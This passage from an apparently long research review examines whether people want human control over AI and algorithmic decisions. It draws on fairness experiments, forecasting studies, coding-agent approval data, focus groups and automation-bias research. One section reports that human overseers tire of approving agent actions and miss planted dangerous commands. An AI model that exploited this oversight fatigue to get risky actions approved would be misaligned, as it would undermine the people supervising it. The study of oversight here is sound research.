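*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a human had no detectable effect on perceived fairness. In the experiment, 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected. Some read that the process was fully automated, and others that a bank employee would oversee the decision if the algorithm's confidence was low. The experiment also varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether Kim could contest the rejection, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Each participant saw one version and rated the procedure on seven aspects of fairness, including consistency, freedom from bias and the chance to correct a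 mistake.

The average rating was practically the same with and without the employee. In a Bayesian analysis, the results were about seven times as likely if the employee had no effect as if the employee had an effect. In exploratory analyses, the employee slightly lowered the ratings for consistency and lack of bias, perhaps because people associate human judgment with favouritism.

The right to contest the rejection clearly raised fairness ratings. The ratings did not differ significantly between letting Kim send new information to the same system and having a different human decide afresh. This supports Wang and colleagues' finding that an appeal matters in its own right, but casts some doubt on whether a human has to hear it. Even with this right, participants did not think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a voice was −1.84 without a right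 to contest, −0.81 with new information and −0.65 with a new human decision.

In their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version included the employee, and 13 said that a human should always make the final decision. But 47 saw speed as an advantage of doing without humans.

### How the design could produce the disagreement

In the hiring experiment, where human involvement mattered a lot to participants, a human made the final decision. In the bank experiment, an employee checked only the cases the algorithm was unsure about, so participants could not know whether anyone had looked at Kim's application. Wang and colleagues convincingly suggest this difference as one reason the results conflict.

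The judges and bank managers in Bansak and Paulson's experiment worked without any help from AI, whereas the human in the hiring experiment always had software to assist her. In the Swiss survey, the most popular arrangement was for a human to decide with advice from AI, and most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted a human and AI together to read their scans. Respondents who had to choose between a judge and an algorithm did not have that option. Some of the gap between 54 and 79 per cent may therefore reflect the appeal of combining humans with AI, rather than the appeal of humans as such.

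People's preferences probably also depend on whose case is at stake. The job seekers chose a system to evaluate themselves, whereas Bansak and Paulson's respondents chose on behalf of society. A voter may care mostly about how many crimes released defendants commit, while a defendant may want somebody to listen to her. Still, observers do not care about performance alone. Yurrita and colleagues' participants judged Kim's case from the outside, and the right to contest the decision still mattered to them.

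The format of the comparison could explain some of the remaining difference. People who see two hiring systems side by side, one with a human and one without, notice the missing human, but they may not think about it when they read a single description. Nussberger and colleagues' slider studies offer some evidence of this. The standardised effect of stakes was twice as large when each respondent saw every combination of stakes and scarcity as when each saw only one (0.12 against 0.06). In another of their studies, some participants read that an AI system made decisions and others that it only made recommendations. The two groups rated explanations as about equally important, though the ratings might have differed if participants had compared the two systems side by side.

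Finally, the experiments differ in subject and year. Other surveys found unusually strong resistance to AI in hiring, and Bansak and Paulson collected their answers before ChatGPT came out. Researchers could test the explanations one at a time. For example, they could repeat the hiring experiment with half the respondents choosing a system for themselves and the other half choosing one for other applicants, a group that Wang and colleagues did not include.

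All four studies asked about hypothetical cases, and people do not always act on the views they express in such studies. The job seekers were more inclined to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24 on a five-point scale) than to believe that employers have the right to decide this way (2.85), so employers can't take continued applications as approval. Wang and colleagues also described the human decision and the appeal without any added wait, though both take time in practice. Adding waiting time to the table as a seventh feature would show how much longer applicants would wait for a person to decide.

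## What people do when they can keep or give up control

The job seekers who preferred a human decision paid nothing for it. Other researchers attached money to the choice or recorded how people use AI systems in their own work and travel. In most of these studies, people gave up more control than survey answers suggest, but they usually kept a little when it was easy to do so.

### A small power to adjust a forecast

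People lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person when they see both make the same mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were especially reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they tested whether giving people some control over the algorithm would change that reluctance.

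Their participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real American high school students on a standardised maths test (a student at the 70th percentile did better than 70 per cent of the others). For each student, they saw the same nine facts that a statistical model used, such as the family's economic status and the student's favourite subject. They learned that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, participants earned a $5 bonus if their forecasts were within 5 percentiles on average, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error.

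Most participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine the bonus. The researchers randomly varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts. A second experiment repeated the task online with 816 people, tighter limits on changes and a bonus of up to 50 cents.

| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory (per cent) | Chose the model, online (per cent) |
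|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32 | 47 |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73 | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76 | 71 |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71 |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68 |

The three online groups that could adjust the forecasts did not differ significantly, though one could move them by up to 10 percentiles and another by only 2. On average, people moved the forecasts by less than they were allowed, by 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

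Money can hardly explain why the smallest adjustment appealed to people. Under the online payment rule, an average error of 17.5 percentiles earned 20 cents. A participant who moved every forecast by 2 percentiles, always in the right direction, could at best have reduced the error to 15.5, which also earned 20 cents. The option to adjust therefore couldn't increase a participant's pay unless the model did unusually well or badly on their 20 students, yet it raised the share choosing the model by 21 percentage points.

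Dietvorst and colleagues had expected people to want to correct the errors they knew the model would make. That explains why participants liked being able to adjust its forecasts, but not why they cared so little about the limit on adjustments, since a change of 2 percentiles will not fix a forecast that is off by 30. The researchers conclude that participants wanted some control over the outcome rather than a lot of it. But some participants may have preferred the adjustable model because it gave their work a purpose, since people who chose the unalterable model still had to enter 20 forecasts of their own that were not used. Others may have seen the ability to adjust as an extra option with no downside. The preference was also not specific to machines. In a supplementary study, people were more willing to use an earlier participant's forecasts if they could modify them.

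Having some control also seems to make people more willing to give it up. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, saw how far off the forecasts were, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30 per cent now chose to rely entirely on the model, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not been able to adjust them. Part of this difference may arise because the second group had made no forecasts of their own and so had not learned how poor their judgement was. The most popular choice in every group was to combine the model's forecasts with their own judgement.

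Dietvorst and colleagues recommend limited adjustment to managers who want employees and customers to accept algorithms. It is cheap, and in the second round of the third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who left it alone (18.2) and much less than those who relied on themselves (24.5). But the same result should worry anyone who wants human control to be "meaningful" in the campaigners' sense, because if people are content with a power that changes almost nothing, their contentment is poor evidence that they could stop a serious error.

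### Advice from a machine or from another person

In those experiments, the alternative to the model was the participant's own judgement, so dislike of algorithms is hard to distinguish from overconfidence. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) avoided this problem by having participants choose between the statistical model's estimates and another person's. They gave the same forecasting task to 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, with an average age of 24. They selected estimates that never differed by more than 2 percentiles for any student whose performance was being forecast. Participants learned that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

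Each participant made this choice four times, once before every block of five students. The researchers randomly assigned 108 people to a delegation group, in which the chosen source's estimate automatically became the participant's answer. The other 184 were in a human-in-the-loop group and could change the estimate as much as they liked before submitting it. In this group, the researchers overrode the choice of source 40 per cent of the time to test whether people were better at correcting a source they had picked, and found that they were not. One randomly drawn forecast determined a bonus of up to 15 Swiss francs.

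The delegation group chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. When participants could adjust its estimates, the share rose by 7 percentage points, to about 73 per cent. This effect is much smaller than the 21 to 44 points that Dietvorst and colleagues found, probably because the designs differed. In their experiments, only people who chose the model could adjust it, while participants in the Swiss experiment could adjust the other person's estimates just as freely. The 7 points therefore measure only how much more people valued control over an algorithm than control over a human adviser. Together with the supplementary study by Dietvorst and colleagues, this suggests that much of the wish to adjust comes from wanting a say in one's own answer, whether an algorithm or a person supplied the first estimate.

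The Swiss participants' preference for the algorithm is consistent with *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which reported that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. Algorithm aversion appears mainly after people have watched an algorithm fail, and Sele and Chugunova gave participants no feedback during the task that would have shown them the algorithm's mistakes.

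The human interventions made the forecasts slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles under delegation and 18.0 with a human in the loop, although people in the loop were more confident in their answers. They changed 63 per cent of the estimates, but made smaller changes to the algorithm's estimates than to the other person's, which is a mild form of automation bias.

Participants were also less likely to change the estimates that were most wrong. Sele and Chugunova classified the worst quarter of the estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants changed 60 per cent of these and 64 per cent of the rest, and made smaller changes to the large errors (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3). The researchers conclude that the human failed as an "emergency brake". But participants had only the same nine facts as the model. A large error usually means that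 a student did far better or worse than those facts would suggest, and participants had no way to see that. A doctor who can examine the patient is better placed to notice a model's error.

The results do not contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because the studies compare adjustment with different alternatives. Letting people adjust a good model's output improves accuracy if they would otherwise ignore the model, but reduces it if they would otherwise use the output unchanged.

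Sele and Chugunova also asked their participants how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75, and half the participants gave more than 85. The same participants had mostly chosen the algorithm, even in the group that could not correct it. Their answers do not necessarily contradict those choices, because the question was about decisions that affect somebody, whereas the forecasts affected only the forecaster, and the delegation group could not keep control. The researchers suggest that participants either did not know that human adjustment made the forecasts less accurate or were willing to accept the loss. The first explanation is likelier, since nobody had told them about it.

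### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a 2021 survey of the field by Lai, Chen and colleagues, warns that results from artificial tasks, such as prescribing medicine for aliens, may not carry over to real applications. Forecasts about real students are less artificial, but they did not affect anyone's education.

Programmers who use AI agents have more at stake. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and by default its first users had to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5 per cent of turns (a turn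 is one stretch of work by the agent) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift in oversight from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In Baum and Laux's terms, users would be moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". That is plausible, but the two trends are averages, so they do not show that the people who stopped approving were the ones who interrupted more. The Decoder reported that the rise in interruptions was small. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In 32 per cent of cases the user wanted to supply missing context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who dislike the agent probably quit long before their 750th session, so some of the apparent growth in trust may come from those users dropping out.

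Later figures suggest less watchful supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they see, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Rejecting a plan may just be a way of refining it. Still, people who had stopped caring about control would not reject plans so often, and the contrast suggests that users exercise control over what the agent sets out to do much more than over each command.

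Developers report similar behaviour. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, who were not a random sample. Sixty-four per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. So did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. But 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34 per cent). More than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy mentioned limits on the agent's actions, or being able to see or undo them.

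### Passengers in driverless taxis

Waymo's robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. According to company figures in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report, paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that the service covered 13 American metropolitan areas by September. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, its highest total in the state so far, according to regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

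Such numbers don't show whether people who tell pollsters they fear driverless cars ride in them anyway. If each ride had carried one passenger and nobody had ridden twice, the passengers would have equalled only about 4 per cent of California's roughly 39 million residents, so a record month would be possible even if nine out of ten Californians told a poll they would never ride in a robotaxi. The growth also partly reflects supply, since Waymo added seven of its first ten cities within a year. To compare what people say with what they do, researchers would have to ask people in a city with robotaxis whether they would ride in one, and then see who did.

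A robotaxi passenger also gives up less control than a driver who switches on a self-driving mode, because she would not have controlled an ordinary taxi either. Decision authority passes from a hired human to a machine, but she keeps personal control over whether to take the ride. Pedestrians and other drivers have no such choice. Liberal.gr mentions federal investigations into how the cars behave around school buses, and concern in San Francisco about stalled cars that police or firefighters have to deal with.

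### Why conduct differs from survey answers

Most Americans in the YouGov survey said they would never trust AI to act for them without review, yet experienced Claude Code users often let it do so. The most obvious reason is that the two groups are different people. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. They also work in a field where they can test the results and often reverse mistakes. Even within this field, Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, compared with 2 per cent for differences between activities such as testing and planning.

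Learning to trust the agent probably matters as well. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People would be expected to check less as the work improved. But trust does not explain all of the evidence. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 per cent of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported no such knowledge or concerns. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. If trust were the main reason for approving quickly, those who knew of the problems should have been more careful.

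Fatigue is the other obvious explanation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be tired of the requests. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned supports this. An outside firm paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. But people who see 50 harmless requests also learn to expect harmless ones, so the decline could partly reflect trust. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

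Companies sometimes make this choice for people, at least by default. Garner Health, an American company, made automatic approval the default for all 550 of its employees. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code on individual and team plans have also started by default in a mode where a second program checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Users can switch back, and those who had already chosen another default can keep it. The earlier figures probably understated people's willingness to let the agent run, because they had to change a setting first. Figures from after August will overstate it, because letting the agent run is now the default.

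The difference between users and the public probably explains most of the gap with the polls. Trust and fatigue are harder to tell apart, and both probably contribute. The change of default offers a partial test, because users who want to approve every action must now make the effort to switch back. The share who do so would be a better measure of that preference than the number of clicks on "approve".

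### Choosing a tool and being judged by one

All the people in these studies were using a system for their own purposes. A forecaster who trusted a bad model lost part of a bonus. A developer who approves a bad command may lose files, but she chose the agent, sees what it produces and can stop using it. By contrast, the warehouse clerk whose job application the software rejected cannot adjust its output by 2 percentiles or interrupt it, and if it improves, she will never see enough of its decisions to learn to trust it.

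When officials use software to make decisions about a person, her protection depends on the habits of whoever operates it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time. Users approve Claude Code's requests at almost the same rate, but with RisCanvi the prisoner bears the consequences of a careless approval. A developer's willingness to stop checking her own agent is therefore little evidence of whether a prisoner, or the developer herself as a job applicant, would accept an official doing the same.

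The closest behavioural evidence for people in the clerk's position would be how often they request a human review when they have a right to one. None of these studies counts such requests, and a count would be easy to misread. Suppose software rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them learn they can request a review, and 40 do. An employer could report that only 4 per cent wanted a human review, although 40 per cent of those who knew about the option used it. Some of the other 60 may have wanted a review but expected it to change nothing.

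A token power would also probably not satisfy the people being judged as easily as it satisfied the forecasters. Participants in the bank experiment thought that the customer had little say, even with a right to contest the loan rejection. The forecasters who could move an estimate by only 2 percentiles at least made the final entry themselves.

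## Interviews and citizens' panels on what control is for

Pollsters use the word "control" without asking people what they would do with it, but researchers who talk to small groups can ask. Participants gave five main reasons for wanting humans in control: to catch errors, to be heard, to have someone to hold responsible, to keep human skills alive, and to limit the power of companies. An arrangement that serves one purpose may not serve another. For example, a recruiter who quietly corrects the software's mistakes catches errors but doesn't give applicants a chance to be heard.

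### Five workshops in four countries

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of what people want from whoever makes decisions about them. At the end of 2019, the researchers held five three-hour workshops in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, each with 12 people of varied age, income and education. Six of the eleven researchers worked for Google, and participants were told who had sponsored the workshops only if they asked.

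After about an hour on machine learning and its uses, groups of six each discussed two of four hypothetical cases: diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and identifying suspects. In each case an organisation had to choose among three systems, and the more accurate ones generally offered less explanation, oversight or chance to appeal. The researchers exaggerated some of these trade-offs to get people talking.

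Participants thought AI was fast, consistent and good at mechanical tasks. One German participant saw no need for a human judge in a parking case if the photograph was accurate. But people doubted that a machine could weigh things it could not measure, such as whether a job applicant would get on with a team or how much a patient was suffering before a hip operation. They pictured hiring software that ticks off degrees and languages but has no gut feeling about the applicant.

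Some participants wanted explanations as grounds for an appeal. Others wanted to know what to do differently to raise a credit score or improve a CV, and a few saw explanations as a sign of respect. One American, though, expected not to understand an explanation and chose the most accurate system, as long as they could still appeal and discuss the result with someone.

People also wanted humanity, meaning compassion and some recognition that they were more than a file. A Finnish participant contrasted a person who explains a decision empathetically with a machine that just says "You're bad".

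These doubts fit the software of 2019 better than that of 2026. Chatbots can now respond at length to a person's circumstances, and some people find them sympathetic. In an April 2026 YouGov interview, an American widower described using Google's chatbot Gemini as "a kind of therapy". The belief that machines are cold may have weakened since the workshops. But a chatbot that seems sympathetic and cannot change a decision would give the applicant only part of what these participants asked for.

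### Catching errors

An accuracy of 95 per cent did not reassure everyone in the workshops. Several people imagined being among the 5 per cent the system got wrong, and one German participant compared the system to poker, in which the best hand can still lose.

A few participants preferred a less accurate system because they thought its decisions would be easier to overturn. In the case about suspects, an American chose the system that was right only 75 per cent of the time, reasoning that the police might use it to speed up an investigation but nobody would trust it enough to use it as evidence. This person was worried about automation bias in other people, which is sensible if a court would treat a match from the more accurate system as proof. In a choice experiment, the same answer would look like indifference to errors.

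People discussing military AI also wanted somebody to check it. *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2024) reports on four online focus groups held in May 2022 with 20 members of the British public. (The paper's table of participants adds up to 21 and shows nobody aged 41 to 50.) The groups accepted AI for processing data, disposing of bombs and warning of attacks, but were generally against letting it make a final decision. They also thought programmers would pass their biases on to it.

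People trusted humans to supervise AI but also blamed humans for its biases, which the researchers find somewhat paradoxical. The two views are consistent if they refer to different people. An officer can catch a programmer's mistake, though she is less likely to notice it if she shares the assumption behind it.

In Estonia, 53 people in six focus groups discussed autonomous weapons over Zoom in the spring of 2021, after watching a video of an armed unmanned vehicle engaging a target in a forest. *Dilemmas of representation in a study of autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2023) reports that more than half put more trust in human decisions, and that most groups would not leave matters of life and death to a machine. For some participants, this depended entirely on the machine's mistakes. One woman said that if it could tell everybody apart correctly, "then I wouldn't trust a person anymore".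 Her reasoning resembles that of the Americans in the 2022 drone experiment who switched to the autonomous drone after reading that it was safer for civilians.

Both military studies have ties to the armed forces. Pekarev is a major in the Estonian Defence Forces. Defence money paid for the British study, one of its authors works for the defence ministry's research laboratory, and the paper recommends communication to allay public concerns. The participants' remarks are no less genuine, but these ties may explain why Hadlington and colleagues often treat a worry as a misunderstanding. For instance, they count the belief that AI stays within limits set by humans as a misconception, but some participants may have meant that it *ought* to.

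### Being heard

Woodruff and colleagues introduce the term **negotiability** for the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the usual criteria. An American in the workshops gave the example of a family left with huge medical bills after a child falls out of a tree. A British participant wanted to be able to tell an employer, "I've got some of the criteria", and ask for a month's trial. Checking for errors would not help in either case, because neither participant was claiming that the system had made a mistake.

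Some people also liked human decision-makers because they are inconsistent. Two Americans agreed that calling a credit card company at eleven and again at one could produce two different answers, so a customer who dislikes the first answer can try again. Procedural justice explains only part of this preference, because these people wanted a better result as well as a hearing.

In Norway, the chance to talk to somebody was one of the main reasons people gave for wanting a human involved. In *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, Schmager, Grøder and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 people aged 18 to 65 in 2022 about a tool that predicts how long someone's sick leave will last, which a public agency was developing to help its case handlers decide where to focus their efforts. Participants tried a prototype web page that explained the tool, showed the case handler's place in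 the process and asked for consent to use their data. Several said that a case handler reassured them. One, imagining the process without a human, asked, "Where should I complain to?" Another pointed out that you can explain to a person what is wrong with a decision.

Two of the 20 participants wanted humans out of the process, for fairness. One said that some people are "very pushy and begging" and may get more as a result, while others with real problems ask for little. This is a serious objection to negotiability. Customers who phone twice gain from the inconsistency that the Norwegian complained about, while those who don't know they can phone, or who lack the time, language or confidence, lose out. We can't tell from this study how common the objection is, because even if the participants had been a random sample, two out of 20 would be compatible with anything from about 1 to 32 per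 cent of the population sharing it.

A British participant who worked in social housing suggested a division of labour that would meet part of it. A chatbot could answer tenants who ask how to pay the rent, and a human would deal with those who can't pay it. A Norwegian participant saw no harm in the prediction tool as long as they could still ask for a meeting. Both would accept a machine for ordinary cases if a person were available for exceptions. This is closer to the opt-out or appeal in the hiring experiment than to a human in the loop, and it still favours people who are willing to ask.

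People do not always welcome contact with officials. One Norwegian had to attend meetings about returning to work while the state was paying for their radiotherapy, and hoped the tool would end such waste.

### Someone to hold responsible

Participants in the British defence groups repeatedly raised accountability. One asked whether the programmer, the person overseeing the drone or "the people who were in the room" would be blamed if an AI system had a building bombed and it turned out to be a school. That question would arise even if the system made fewer mistakes than a soldier. An earlier British citizens' jury on automated decisions, which Woodruff and colleagues summarise, also valued accountability.

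By the end of the discussions, according to Pekarev, the Estonian groups agreed that whoever gives the order to use an autonomous weapon should answer for any unlawful killing. However, the mentions he counted were more spread out than this implies. The commander received nine, the chief of defence seven, the state five, the operator and the software engineer three each, and the head of state two.

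If the purpose of control is to make the commander who gives the order responsible, no human in the loop has to approve each shot. But holding the commander responsible may be unfair if they could not have foreseen or stopped what the weapon did. Pekarev replies that everyone knows such weapons are risky, so an officer who uses one accepts the consequences. This argument is stronger when a weapon is known to be prone to failure than when it has a rare fault that its makers concealed.

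Responsibility was not the Estonians' only concern, as their answers to two further questions show.

| If war broke out (number of participants) | Unmanned vehicles | Human soldiers | Both | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which should defend your country? | 22 | 9 | 3 | 19 |
| Which would you rather have on the enemy side? | 16 | 17 | – | 20 |

Those who chose vehicles for their own defence mostly wanted to save the lives of fellow citizens. One participant who chose soldiers wanted to be protected by people "so I know who is responsible for my life". Pekarev concludes that participants would rather fight human enemies than robots, but the split was nearly even, at 17 to 16.

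He also treats the answers to the first question as support for autonomous weapons. The question mentioned only unmanned vehicles, which a soldier can steer remotely, so people could choose the vehicles and still want a human to control every shot. That reading is consistent with Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, study shows* (2022), an article about a European study led by the Estonian Military Academy. It quotes the social psychologist Wolfgang Wagner, who concluded that most civilians would accept self-driving military vehicles only if a human controlled them "at all times".

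### Keeping human skill

Accuracy mattered most to workshop participants when they discussed strokes. One Finn said a good explanation is little comfort "if you're already in a casket". Yet some who would have let the machine make the diagnosis worried about the effect on medicine. One German preferred a system with an 85 per cent success rate to doctors who were wrong a quarter of the time, with the sole reservation that knowledge of the disease would be lost without explanations. A Finn hoped that doctors might learn from the machine's reasons, whether right or wrong.

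The patient in this example gains nothing from the explanation, which is meant for the profession and for later patients whose doctors may have to work without the machine. Having a doctor sign off each diagnosis would not preserve their ability to do so, because people do not stay good at reading scans by approving readings they did not make.

Others feared for abilities unrelated to any profession. Many of the Estonians were concerned that AI encourages people to give up human ways of thinking and behave more like robots. The same worry came up in the YouGov interviews, in which an AI system questioned 1,184 American adults between 15 and 30 April 2026. It first asked what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then asked up to 12 follow-up questions, adapted to each answer. Software helped sort the conversations into 13 themes and score them. The theme with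 the highest engagement score, 7.7 out of 10, covered AI's effects on relationships, emotional life and human skills.

That theme also includes companionship and mental health, so the score does not show how much people care about skill in particular. But it is consistent with Pew's open question, in which the erosion of human abilities and connections was the most common reason people gave for seeing high risks in AI. Rather than supervise AI, people with this worry may want to keep doing some things themselves, which no form of oversight provides.

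### Limiting the power of companies

In the YouGov interviews, 32 per cent of people talked about the responsibility of AI companies and whether to trust them, mostly in negative terms. Nineteen per cent discussed regulation and governance. One woman wanted strict national and global watchdogs that excluded AI companies, because she did not trust the companies to put anything before profit. Another did not want heads of AI companies like Elon Musk and Sam Altman to determine how her government should act. Fears about long-term risks, including AI that escapes human control, came up in 20 per cent of the interviews.

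A question about what to tell company leaders makes people think of companies, so the 32 per cent does not measure how many would raise the subject unprompted. The participants had also chosen to chat with an AI interviewer, which people who want nothing to do with AI would probably decline. Most of them (63 per cent) mentioned AI as a help in everyday life. YouGov says the group does not represent the country, but still sums up the results as what Americans want, including AI "firmly under human control". It does not say how many people raised the closest theme, that humans need to keep ultimate authority.

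Some participants wanted personal control over a company's product. One man asked for settings that would let him choose when an AI system should make suggestions and when it should act, and for an easy way to have his data deleted. A company could grant all of this without giving up any of the power that worried the two women, who wanted institutional control.

How much control people want also depends on who runs the system. In the Norwegian study, 19 of the 20 participants consented to the use of the prediction tool, some without reading all the information, because they trusted the government. One of them said they would trust a telecommunications company less, since such firms sell information to others. Schmager and colleagues note that trust in government is particularly high in Norway, so the same prototype might have fared much worse elsewhere.

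A German participant in the 2019 workshops raised a different problem of power, one that can arise without bad intentions. If every employer used the same AI system, a person could send a thousand applications and always be told "You are out". Today, three employers might apply three different standards. A recruiter at each firm would restore that variety only if she formed her own opinion. A rule against one supplier dominating the market might help applicants more.

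### What people ask for after deliberation

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, ran a deliberative project with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton in 2024. Pairs of local researchers recruited participants and helped design workshops, which the institute combined with interviews and observation (O'Keeffe, 2025, *Making good*). The researchers looked for people with experience of poverty, disability or other kinds of exclusion, or from communities that those in power do not listen to. Participants discussed what they meant by "public good" before they turned to AI, to make it easier for them to reject the technology.

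The participants wanted more autonomy and control over how AI enters their lives, and much of what they wanted was collective. The Belfast group wrote letters to local representatives more than to the national government. Some people in the Southampton group called for citizens to deliberate on local decisions, though that group also put the most weight on individual choice. The institute and the participants together drew up four expectations of AI, including that it be used only "where necessary and effective".

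Polls rarely ask about a neighbourhood's power to decide whether its council uses AI at all. They usually ask about personal settings or a national regulator. The demand for local control grew out of older grievances. Participants mentioned a university that had demolished public spaces, and a council they suspected of neglecting residents in its dealings with the docks. Natoya Whyte, one of the Brixton researchers, explained that communities that feel unheard begin to talk about controlling local resources. The recruiters sought out people with such experiences, so the participants' distrust is not good evidence of attitudes across Britain. Their views are better evidence of what people want after decisions made elsewhere have gone against them.

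None of these studies included the same question about human control before and after people learned about AI, so they cannot show whether the demand for it rose or fell. The Norwegian interviews come closest, with a repeated question about comfort with AI in public services. Before trying the prototype, ten participants said they would be comfortable, eight were neutral and two were sceptical. Afterwards 40 per cent (eight people) gave a higher rating and 20 per cent (four people) a lower one, although the individual changes listed in the paper include only seven increases. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, at least eight of the twelve changes would have been increases about one time in five.

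The question had also changed, from AI in public services generally to "such a tool", and this tool came with a case handler. People may have felt more comfortable because they saw that a human would remain. If so, they wanted control as much as before, and the prototype provided it.

There is better evidence that discussion changes the form of the demand for human control. Woodruff and colleagues found that opinions about a use of AI often depended on exactly what the humans and the machine would each do, and when. Participants who had begun by talking about a "human element" went on to distinguish a parking fine from a prison sentence, and a job they could apply for elsewhere from a diagnosis they would get only once. The last distinction gives some support to the idea that people want a human involved when a decision is hard to reverse. The surveys on particular decisions could not separate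 reversibility from the size of the stakes. But participants were working from cases and trade-offs supplied in the workshops, and a different set might have led them to other distinctions.

Small groups can also miss opinions. If one person in ten holds a view, there is a 12 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 20 holds it (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and anyone who does may keep quiet in front of the others. Except for the YouGov interviews, the discussions took place between 2019 and 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Most participants were thinking of a system that makes decisions about people, and they asked for somebody to complain to. An agent that deletes files or spends money may do the damage before anyone knows to complain.

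## Whether human overseers catch the machine's errors

Many people in the surveys and workshops wanted a human involved to notice when the machine was wrong. Researchers have tested whether humans do notice, and most of the results are discouraging. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cited such results and urged governments to stop relying on human oversight as a safeguard. Others accept much of his evidence but think oversight could work if overseers had better working conditions, or if institutions monitored them.

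### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the overseer does nothing because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, the overseer follows the system's incorrect advice despite contrary evidence. A radiologist might overlook a tumour that the software failed to mark, or order a biopsy because it marked a harmless shadow. Requiring the radiologist to approve every alert guards only against the needless biopsy, because the software gave no alert for the tumour.

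**Selective adherence** means following a system's advice when it fits one's prejudices and disregarding it when it doesn't. In experiments published in 2023, public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this and for a tendency to defer to machines more than to people. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence they had. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence that participants followed the prediction more often when it came from the algorithm.

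A second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, gave the same result. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. In another experiment, with Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no automation bias, but they found no selective adherence either. They ran it shortly after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and they think the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

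The experiments found no automation bias, but they only compared deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, so they would not have detected people deferring too much to both. Selective adherence is also harder to detect than automation bias. An official who corrects the machine's mistakes about most teachers but lets through those about a minority will look conscientious, while one who approves everything leaves an obvious record.

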